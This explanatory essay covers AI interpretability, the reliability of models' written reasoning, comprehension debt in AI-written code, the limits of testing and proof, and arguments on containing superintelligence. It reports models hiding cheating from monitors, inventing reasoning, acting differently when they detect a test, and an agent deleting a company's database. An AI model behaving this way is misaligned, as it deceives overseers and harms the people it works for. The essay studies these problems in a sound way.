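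Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. It looks for concepts that fit into a single token, which many do not, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Anthropic also invited outside assessments, published in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads a team in the same field at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the main findings on another company's model, so they are probably not peculiar to Claude. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but he also expects many false alarms. He does not think it will reliably flag everything important, though he says basically no existing method does.

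### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than the network's activity, and writing it often helps the model get the right answer, since each new word depends on the words before it. It would greatly help developers if the text were also a complete and accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

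Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that much of a model's reasoning happens silently, and that a model might consider a harmful plan or cheat on a safety test without writing anything about it. The company's researchers had already traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given an answer to aim for and worked backwards from it, inventing an intermediate step that would lead there. The steps it wrote down looked like a calculation that had produced the answer.

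In 2025 Anthropic's researchers also measured how often models leave things out of their written reasoning. They slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. OpenAI reported in the same year that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to catch it cheating on programming tasks. But when its researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

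Developers therefore learn something important when a model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result, but much less when it writes nothing of the kind. The same is true of human explanations to some extent. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people also invent accounts of how their own minds work. But people have long experience of one another's excuses and mistakes, and they have had only a few years to learn how a language model's explanations go wrong.

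### Could a better design remove the opacity?

Erden blames the opacity on present methods. Erden thinks engineers can reasonably expect to understand a system that has learned from vast amounts of data at some higher level of abstraction, or one level at a time, as they can with most other machines, even though such a system cannot be simple throughout. Neural networks do not allow this because they consist of huge numbers of interconnected units with no planned division into parts. Erden dismisses most current research on explaining networks as analysis after the fact, and wants a new kind of learning system, built up from parts people can understand and modeled on the way living things develop.

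Others suspect that capable systems are necessarily hard to understand. Programmers tried for decades to write explicit rules for recognising images and using language, and Erden agrees that those methods often struggled. One likely reason is that no short set of rules covers these tasks. Doing them well may require an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge, such as what to do with numbers ending in 6 and 9, and a system that had them all would be too large for one person to follow. The work of Lindsey and colleagues lends this view support, though they do not argue that opacity is inevitable. They report that their most consistent finding was the massive complexity behind even simple answers, and they expect the mechanisms to become harder to guess as models improve. They compare networks to living organisms, in which the simple process of evolution has produced intricate machinery.

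The two sides are partly talking about different things. The argument from ability explains why a capable system has to be large, but it does not show that the system has to be disordered, and most of Erden's complaints are about disorder. A dictionary contains far more than anyone can remember, but it is easy to use because the entries are in order. If someone cut it up and shuffled the pieces, it would contain the same information but be almost useless.

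Training, however, gives networks some internal structure. Erden describes them as flat and without such structure, which is largely true of what their designers put in. But Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate mechanisms for the size of a sum and its last digit, and no one designed the small set of patterns that the Jacobian lens picks out. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented concepts in a form common to several languages more often than a smaller, less capable model did. One general mechanism may be easier to study than a separate one for each language, so more ability could make some parts of a network easier to understand.

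The best evidence for Erden's view would be a system that people can follow and that uses language as well as a neural network does. Nobody has built one, and Erden acknowledges that no mainstream method can reliably give a network the modular structure it would need. The failure of older rule-based programs does not prove that such a system is impossible, because programmers had to write those rules by hand, while Erden wants the system to learn them. A working system would probably still be so large that each person could understand only a part, as with the biggest conventional programs. But someone who needed to know why a particular part was there could look it up.

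## Do people lose understanding when AI writes their software?

A person can understand the code an AI model writes by reading it line by line, though reading the model's own weights that way would be almost useless. AI-written software therefore doesn't have to be opaque to its owners. But someone still has to read it, and models now produce code faster than many teams can read it.

Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026). At one organisation in that study, AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million lines a month, 45 times the earlier rate. These are the companies' own figures, and nobody outside has checked them. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work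 done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in the code repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, it found them in 17 per cent of changes, which is a minimum because some AI use leaves no trace.

### A debt in people's heads

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a loan, because it saves time now but creates work later. Programmers call this technical debt. Developers take on comprehension debt, also called cognitive debt, when they accept code but put off understanding it.

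Technical debt is a problem in the code, while comprehension debt is a gap in people's understanding of it, so a team can have one without the other. A programmer who rushes out a messy script may know exactly which shortcuts she took. Her colleagues might accept a tidy, well-tested payment module from an AI model and have no idea why it retries a failed payment three times. Tidying the code reduces technical debt, but if an AI model does the tidying, the team may understand the code even less than before. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, and found that engineers sometimes blame messy code for difficulties that come from a lack of understanding.

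Developers don't have to understand all the code they use. They have always used libraries they have never read, and Tavantzis and colleagues count a gap in understanding as debt only if the team knows too little for the work it has to do, now or later. A team that throws a script away after one use never has to make up for not understanding it. The comparison with a loan is misleading in one way, because a borrower knows how much they owe. Lyu and colleagues use the term for understanding that developers knowingly defer, but many of the sources that Tavantzis and colleagues review describe a gap that nobody notices until something breaks. Peter Naur thought a program died when the team that held its theory broke up, and AI-written code may never have had such a team.

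### Finding errors in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether developers understand code they produced with an AI model as well as code they wrote themselves. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each wrote one small program alone, produced another by chatting with the language model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of a third. The programs did simple jobs, such as calculating an invoice or removing the last line break from a text. Participants had to revise their code until it passed the researchers' tests.

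The researchers had not said they would test participants' understanding. They planted four errors in each program a participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The errors included changing a plus to a minus and shifting a number by one. Participants had to find them by reading the code.

| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
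| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted for participant and task | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had produced with the model much better than a stranger's code, but somewhat less well than code they had written themselves. The evidence for the first difference is strong. The second only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.043), and the saving in time per error could be anywhere from 1 to 38 per cent.

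Participants took almost 25 minutes on average to write a program alone and about 14 and a half with the model. They spent half a minute longer looking for errors in the AI-produced code than in their own, yet missed 20 per cent of them, compared with about 12 per cent in their own code. Dealing with a missed error in an invoice program can easily take longer than the ten minutes saved by using the model.

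The results also depended on how people used the model. Participants took longer to find errors if more of their final code came from the model, or if they pasted in the task description instead of writing their own prompts. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them described moving on once the tests passed and leaving any problems for later.

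Each program in this experiment was a single short method. Three participants saw little difference at that size but expected one in larger programs. Finding a planted error may also depend as much on remembering the code as on understanding it. Participants credited memory for 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own code and 34 per cent of those they found in the AI-produced code. Participants also used a chat window, whereas many developers now hand whole tasks to agents and see less of the code. Oertel and colleagues describe another study in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

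### Learning a new library

Using AI can also affect how much developers learn about their tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

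The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70 per cent of the time.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.391). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, but the group without AI still learned more. The gap in learning was widest on questions about debugging. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think that people learned the library largely by fixing their own errors. Developers also need debugging skills to check code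 written by an AI model.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
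| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people in the last row used generated code, like the four in the first, but then asked questions about it. This suggests that people can accept code from a model and still learn from it. However, the groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been keener learners to begin with.

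Anthropic publicised this result although it sells a coding agent, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it. The trial lasted only about an hour, though, and participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, so it cannot show how much a developer knows after using a library with AI for a year. Two smaller experiments that Oertel and colleagues summarise, with 15 and 21 participants, found no clear difference in understanding with and without AI, but they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

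Both of the larger experiments compare people who use AI with people who do the same work unaided, but often nobody would do the work without AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do. About 37 per cent described work they could not do before, and some said they had learned new skills in the process. A developer who builds a first phone app with AI may understand it poorly and still know more about phone apps than before. The survey relies on self-reports, however. Even if the developer learns something, the organisation may end up with an app that nobody can repair.

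### Handing the repairs back to the AI

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 more. All of them build coding agents, and most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies and used agents every day, so they had run into these problems earlier than most developers. One had not written any code by hand in six months but had submitted more than 100,000 lines.

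Several interviewees described the same sequence, in which the agent produces code faster than anyone can review it, the code works, and the team moves on. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "there is really no way to read it". Another knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt they had no choice but to carry on. The code was also often hard to follow. Agents added new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and in one case left about a thousand duplicated lines. Technical debt of this kind makes comprehension debt harder to reduce.

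When such code fails, some teams ask an AI model to find the cause and fix it, then run regression tests to check that features that worked before still work. This can go well for a long time, but the team does not learn why the code failed, so it is no better prepared for the next fault. In the survey, only 53.9 per cent of those who rated this practice thought it effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices listed.

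Having AI write the software also makes the team dependent on a model that someone else controls. Interviewees reported that a provider's update to the model could change how their systems behaved even when they had changed nothing. A human colleague who fixes a fault usually remembers something about it a month later, but an AI agent loses what it worked out when the session ends, unless somebody has it write down the reasons.

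One interviewee argued that programmers had faced the same situation when compilers first translated programming languages into machine code. Many people wanted to check the output then, and hardly anyone does today. People can indeed stop reading one level of a system if they can trust the level above it. But a programming language has precise rules, so a programmer can work out from the source code what the compiled program will do. An instruction in English leaves gaps, which the AI model has to fill in. More capable models will more often fill them in as the developer intended, but the developer will still have to read or test the code to find out how they were filled.

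The same interviewee hoped to avoid the problem by keeping the specification and tests and having AI regenerate the code whenever it needed to change. This would work if the specification contained everything that mattered, but important knowledge often goes unrecorded, as the Ariane 4 engineers' reasoning did.

### A company that doubled its output

If lost understanding does serious damage, the damage should eventually show up at companies that use AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year, measured in pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January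 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect was smaller, a 1.46-fold increase, after they compared each developer with their own earlier record and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

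The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI found it no harder to maintain. These results count against the claim that unread code soon fails.

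The company's review process changed a great deal:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold. For every 100 pull requests before the push, there were about 310 in an equal period at the end, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99. The person who submitted the code may have read it, but the company has no record that anyone else did.

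Steady revert rates are good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, as He and colleagues say, but weak evidence about whether developers understand the code. Developers revert a change only after someone notices that it is bad, and they can do so with little knowledge of how it works. The researchers add that their measures miss defects that nobody has traced, service failures, and how hard the code is to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for work overall, and the records do not show whether the bugs were old or came with the new code.

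The study also ended too early to show whether developers lose understanding over time. The share of AI-authored code rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the records stopped. The structure of the compiler in Naur's example took about ten years to deteriorate. Developers who wrote prompts for a module in February can still remember in April what they wanted from it. AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which suggests that understanding mattered, although the 12 per cent increase could be due to chance. The older code may depend on more knowledge that nobody wrote down, but it also uses older technology, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

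### What tests and reviews establish

Tests show whether a program gives the right answer only in the cases somebody thought to check. Suppose a shop asks for a ten per cent discount on "large orders, from £100", and an AI model writes code that gives the discount only above £100. If the tests try orders of £50 and £150, the code passes. A customer who spends exactly £100 pays too much, and nobody at the shop knows that the code excludes that amount. If the same model also writes the tests, they may repeat the mistake, because they are based on the same reading of the request.

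In the error-finding experiment, participants' own programs and their AI-produced ones had all passed the researchers' tests, but the participants understood the two kinds to different degrees. Passing tests therefore doesn't show how well the people responsible for a program understand it.

Tests are most useful when something independent defines the right answer. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, has described using AI to port it to another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. A port suits this kind of testing because the old program shows what the new one should do, so developers can give both the same input and compare the results. With enough comparisons, a team can reasonably trust a port that nobody has read in full. They know less about inputs they have not compared, and they cannot use the old program to check features it never had.

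A colleague who reviews a code change catches some of what tests miss and also learns about that part of the system. An AI reviewer may be just as good at finding bugs, but no second person learns anything from its review. Replacing human review with automated review can therefore leave the number of defects unchanged while fewer people know the code.

The decline in human attention may extend beyond AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI. They may have been reviewing less carefully, or they may have had less to say. AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap.

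### Remedies

The practitioners whose writings Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed have many suggestions. The most direct is a comprehension gate, a rule that nobody may merge code until they can explain how it works, how it might fail and why it takes the approach it does. In one version, the AI agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. Others recommend keeping each change small enough to review in one sitting, recording the reasons for decisions, and rotating responsibility so that several people know each part. These ideas are sensible, but they come from practitioners' accounts of their own work, and the researchers call for studies to test them. The ratings in the survey by Lyu and colleagues are also opinions.

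Experiments on memory bear indirectly on these proposals. Oertel and colleagues describe three, each with 172 people, in which participants who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming, almost all of the harm disappeared, even though they had to use the aid. Nobody has yet shown that the same is true of code, but if it is, a comprehension gate could help just by letting developers know that someone will ask them about the code.

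Some practitioners recommend typing out generated code by hand to absorb it. In the Trio trial, participants who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it and scored no better on the quiz. Participants were not randomly assigned to type or paste, but the result fits the rest of the trial, in which the high scorers were those who asked questions.

Remedies also use up some of the time that AI saves. In that trial, the people who let the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, while the two who stopped to question the generated code took 24, about as long as people without AI. In the error-finding experiment, the model saved ten minutes, which would have left room for several minutes of study. A team that wants to keep most of the speed therefore has to choose which code to understand well. Practitioners suggest reserving that effort for code that handles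 logins, payments, database changes or the deletion of data. Mistakes in such code are much harder to undo than mistakes in page layout, and an AI agent has already deleted one company's database.

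## Can anyone prove in advance what a system will do?

A team that cannot read all its code can still test it. Months of running without a fault seem to justify some trust in a program, and statisticians can calculate how much. This is often enough for everyday software, but no practical amount of testing is enough for systems that must almost never fail. A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, but proofs also have limits, and some writers argue that these limits make advanced AI impossible to control.

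### How long a test would have to run

Engineers often quote a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems on airliners. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the target is not extravagant.

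Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and the test resembles real use. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

e^(−*T*/10⁹) = 0.05, so *T* = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

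That is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. A year without failure supports only the claim that the system fails less than once in about 2,900 hours. Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but even 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a system had a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers testing one unit should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units the expected wait would be 114 years, but such equipment is so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

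Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a person with no prior opinion of a system, after seeing it run for *T* hours without a failure, should give only even odds that it will run another *T* hours without one. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

Finding and fixing faults during testing gives diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one set of test records, Littlewood and Strigini found that the ratio of total testing time to the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 22 to 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer would have to count testing time from zero again after each repair.

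Spare parts protect a system against unreliable hardware, and some engineers have tried the same approach with software. Three teams write the program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testers could easily miss this. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year's test would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of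 more than 300.

Testing works much better for modest targets. A claim of one failure in 10,000 hours requires ten copies to run without fault for about four months. Butler and Finelli also allow that testers could show that a system meets the highest standard in little over a year if it normally receives one input a day and they can feed it ten a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

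All these calculations hold only if the system behaves the same way under test as in use. That is doubtful for some AI models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in a blackmail test seems to have depended partly on signs that the situation was fictional. Each time a developer retrains a model, the hours of testing on the old version also become weaker evidence of how the new one will behave.

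Airlines flew aircraft with software that nobody could validate to this standard. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, relied on computers to stay in the air. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight computers, quotes the head of avionics at the British aviation authority, which had certified the aircraft, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software. The paper proposes designing a system from the start so that engineers can rigorously validate it.

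### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program and input.

The proof supposes that such a procedure, *H*, exists and uses it to write a program, *D*. *D* takes the text of any program and runs *H* to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. *D* then does the opposite of what *H* predicts. When *D* is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

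Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. One can show this by turning the new question into the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send an e-mail. To find out whether some program *P* stops on an input *x*, write a new program with two instructions:

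1. Run *P* on *x* in a sealed simulation, where it cannot send anything.
2. Send an e-mail.

Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it will ever send an e-mail. Take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P* with its e-mail blocked, then sends an e-mail if *P* stops. The new program sends an e-mail if *P* stops and not otherwise, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument shows that no checker can determine for every program whether it will delete files or move money.

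The theorem is about what a program computes, not its text. It is easy to check whether a program is more than 100 lines long. You can also check whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long.

Real computers have a fixed amount of memory, so in principle the theorem does not apply to them. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no outside input can be in only 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But a single kilobyte allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, too many for anyone to make use of this.

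Rice's theorem implies that any checker must sometimes give a wrong answer, give no answer or refuse to judge, but people can still prove things about particular programs. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be very useful. In 2003 an automatic tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, contained no run-time errors of certain kinds, including the kind of overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. Astrée sometimes raises false alarms about sound programs, and its developers had to tune it for this kind of software to eliminate them.

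Nobody can yet prove what some programs will do. One example is the rule mentioned earlier, which halves even numbers and triples odd numbers and adds one. It takes only a few lines of code, but nobody has proved that it reaches 1 from every starting number. Programmers seldom need to answer such a question, though, and when they do, they can usually write the program another way.

### What a proof covers

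Here is a program simple enough to prove correct by hand. It starts a total at 0, then adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n*. The specification is that the total should end at *n*(*n* + 1)/2. After *i* additions the total should be *i*(*i* + 1)/2, which is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true after *i* additions, the next one adds *i* + 1:

*i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2

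So it is also true after the next addition, and therefore for every *n*. No amount of testing could establish this. Yet on a computer that stores whole numbers in the common 32-bit format, the program fails when *n* reaches 65,536, because the total no longer fits. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that numbers have no maximum size. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned that a piece of his code might contain bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

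Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues in Australia completed a far larger proof in 2009. Their program, seL4, is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. It controls what memory and devices every other program can use. It has about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, compared with roughly two person-years to design and write the kernel. It shows that the C code does only what the specification allows, so the kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop or writes outside its own memory, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

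In 2009 the seL4 proof depended on the hardware, the compiler, the kernel's assembly code and boot code, and the handling of certain memory caches all being correct. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking its output. The proofs still depend on the hardware, which is risky. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors leaked secrets through tiny differences in timing, a kind of leak the proofs did not cover.

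seL4 is a clear counterexample to the idea that undecidability makes proof hopeless, because a kernel is complicated and its users rely on it. It also shows how much proof costs. At the same rate per line, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Changes are expensive too. One new feature altered less than 5 per cent of seL4's code but took about a person-year to verify, because it affected so many other parts.

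### The trouble with specifications

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs could never give people the confidence in software that they give in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Nobody, they argued, would do this for thousands of pages of tedious detail about a payroll program. They also pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what they want, and no proof can show that a formal specification captures it. They thought the specification for a real program would be about as long and intricate as the code.

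A specification can leave out something the customer needs. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and someone could prove it correct. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. King Midas made the same mistake, and proving that a program meets its specification does not prevent it.

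Computers have largely removed the worry that human readers will miss mistakes in a long proof. The seL4 team wrote its proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step with a small central core, so people need to trust only that core and not 200,000 lines of argument. The worry that the specification is wrong is harder to remove. The seL4 team could reduce it by proving properties of the specification itself, for example that it prevents one program from changing another's data without permission. People can judge a short statement like this much more easily than a whole kernel. When engineers cannot write a complete specification, they can also settle for a partial one, such as the absence of overflow.

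Littlewood and Strigini raised the same two difficulties in 1993. They thought better techniques would greatly reduce errors in proofs, but that the formal model might still not match the real world. They also thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which proofs already did.

Later experience supports both sides. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing C compilers with random programs. They found more than 325 faults, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code. One of them, CompCert, had a core with a machine-checked proof. They found faults in its unverified parts but none in the core, despite some six years of computing time. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 faults, all in the specifications,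 the verification tools or the unverified code around the proofs.

### The argument from computability

The best-known attempt to turn undecidability into a theorem about AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. They describe it as a program *R* that receives the state of the world, *D*, as its input and acts on the result. Containing it means blocking it when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allowing it to act otherwise. Their argument runs as follows:

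1. Anyone who wants to contain *R* needs a procedure that decides whether *R* will harm people, given *D*.
2. No procedure can decide this for every program and input.
3. A superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input.
4. So no procedure can contain a superintelligent machine.

The proof of the second step is correct. It repeats the e-mail argument, replacing the instruction that sends an e-mail with one that harms people. The third step is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. Builders could reply that they have only one particular program to check, but that reply fails if the assumption holds, because the input to that program can contain any other program.

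*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), rejects the assumption that an AI system would run arbitrary programs. Engineers could build one that does not, and solving the problems people care about does not seem to require running arbitrary programs. In principle, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and others can often guess the result. CSER grants that an AI system may still be very hard to predict in practice.

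Even if the machine can run any program, the argument has another weakness. An operating system runs whatever programs its users install, and nobody can determine in general what those programs will do. Yet the seL4 proofs establish that no program can reach memory the kernel has not given it access to. The proofs don't predict any program's behaviour, because they concern what the kernel permits. In practice this reply is limited, because a program can do harm through a channel it is allowed to use, as when an AI model gives dangerous advice to the person it is meant to help. Blocking that would require specifying which advice is dangerous, which no kernel can do.

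The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the procedure must allow every harmless action as well as block every harmful one. A procedure that blocked anything doubtful would fail this test and still keep people safe. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that such caution could deprive people of much of the benefit of a superintelligence. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that containment is impossible. They also accept that a checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate. IMDEA Networks, one author's institute, was much less careful in its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, which reported that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible.

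Alfonseca and colleagues also compare the problem to busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They note that nobody knew the record for programs with five internal states, and infer that a vastly larger AI system must be harder to judge. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and amateurs settled the five-state case by proving that a program discovered in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, runs longer than any other five-state program that stops. They checked the proof by computer. With six states, however, one program's behaviour depends on an unsolved problem much like the halving and tripling rule. Very small programs can therefore be extremely hard to predict, but researchers choose busy beavers because they are extreme cases. People build most useful programs, even very large ones, so that they can reason about at least some of what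 the programs do.

### Yampolskiy's case against control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and extends it in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He asks how people can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that the problem has no solution, because complete control of such a system is impossible and anything less is not enough when a mistake could end humanity.

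To show that complete control is impossible, he describes four kinds of control, using the example of what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them.

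Yampolskiy uses a paradox to rule out perfect explicit control. If someone orders a machine to disobey, obeying the order counts as disobedience and disobeying it counts as obedience. This shows that no machine can carry out every order, but control doesn't require that. People control a bath tap even though it can't be open and closed at once, and a machine that reports a contradictory order and waits for another is still under control. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for delegated control, where the machine makes the decisions by definition. He treats the other two kinds as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control, but his main support for this is a sketch of how control falls as capability rises.

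He adds impossibility results from many other fields. One, about fairness, shows that if a trait is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect test for it cannot have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate, and the same share of correct positive results in both groups. Another is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet a certain list of reasonable conditions. Results like these are relevant to anyone who hopes to give an AI system a single set of values that satisfies everybody, but they have little bearing on whether people can stop the system.

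His argument that nobody can predict a superintelligence is more direct. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. This argument applies only to exact predictions of each decision. A beginner can safely predict that a strong chess program will beat them and play only legal moves, without predicting its individual moves. Control often requires this kind of knowledge. A bank wants to know that a program will never transfer more than a set amount, and may not care how it chooses the payments.

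The premise that only complete safety is acceptable is also open to doubt. Yampolskiy holds that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. Small risks do add up over time, but their size still matters a great deal. A 1 per cent chance of disaster each year leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century, while a 0.01 per cent chance each year leaves a 99 per cent chance. Yampolskiy comes close to accepting this when he writes that a system balanced between capability and control could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk.

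### Running only what people can verify

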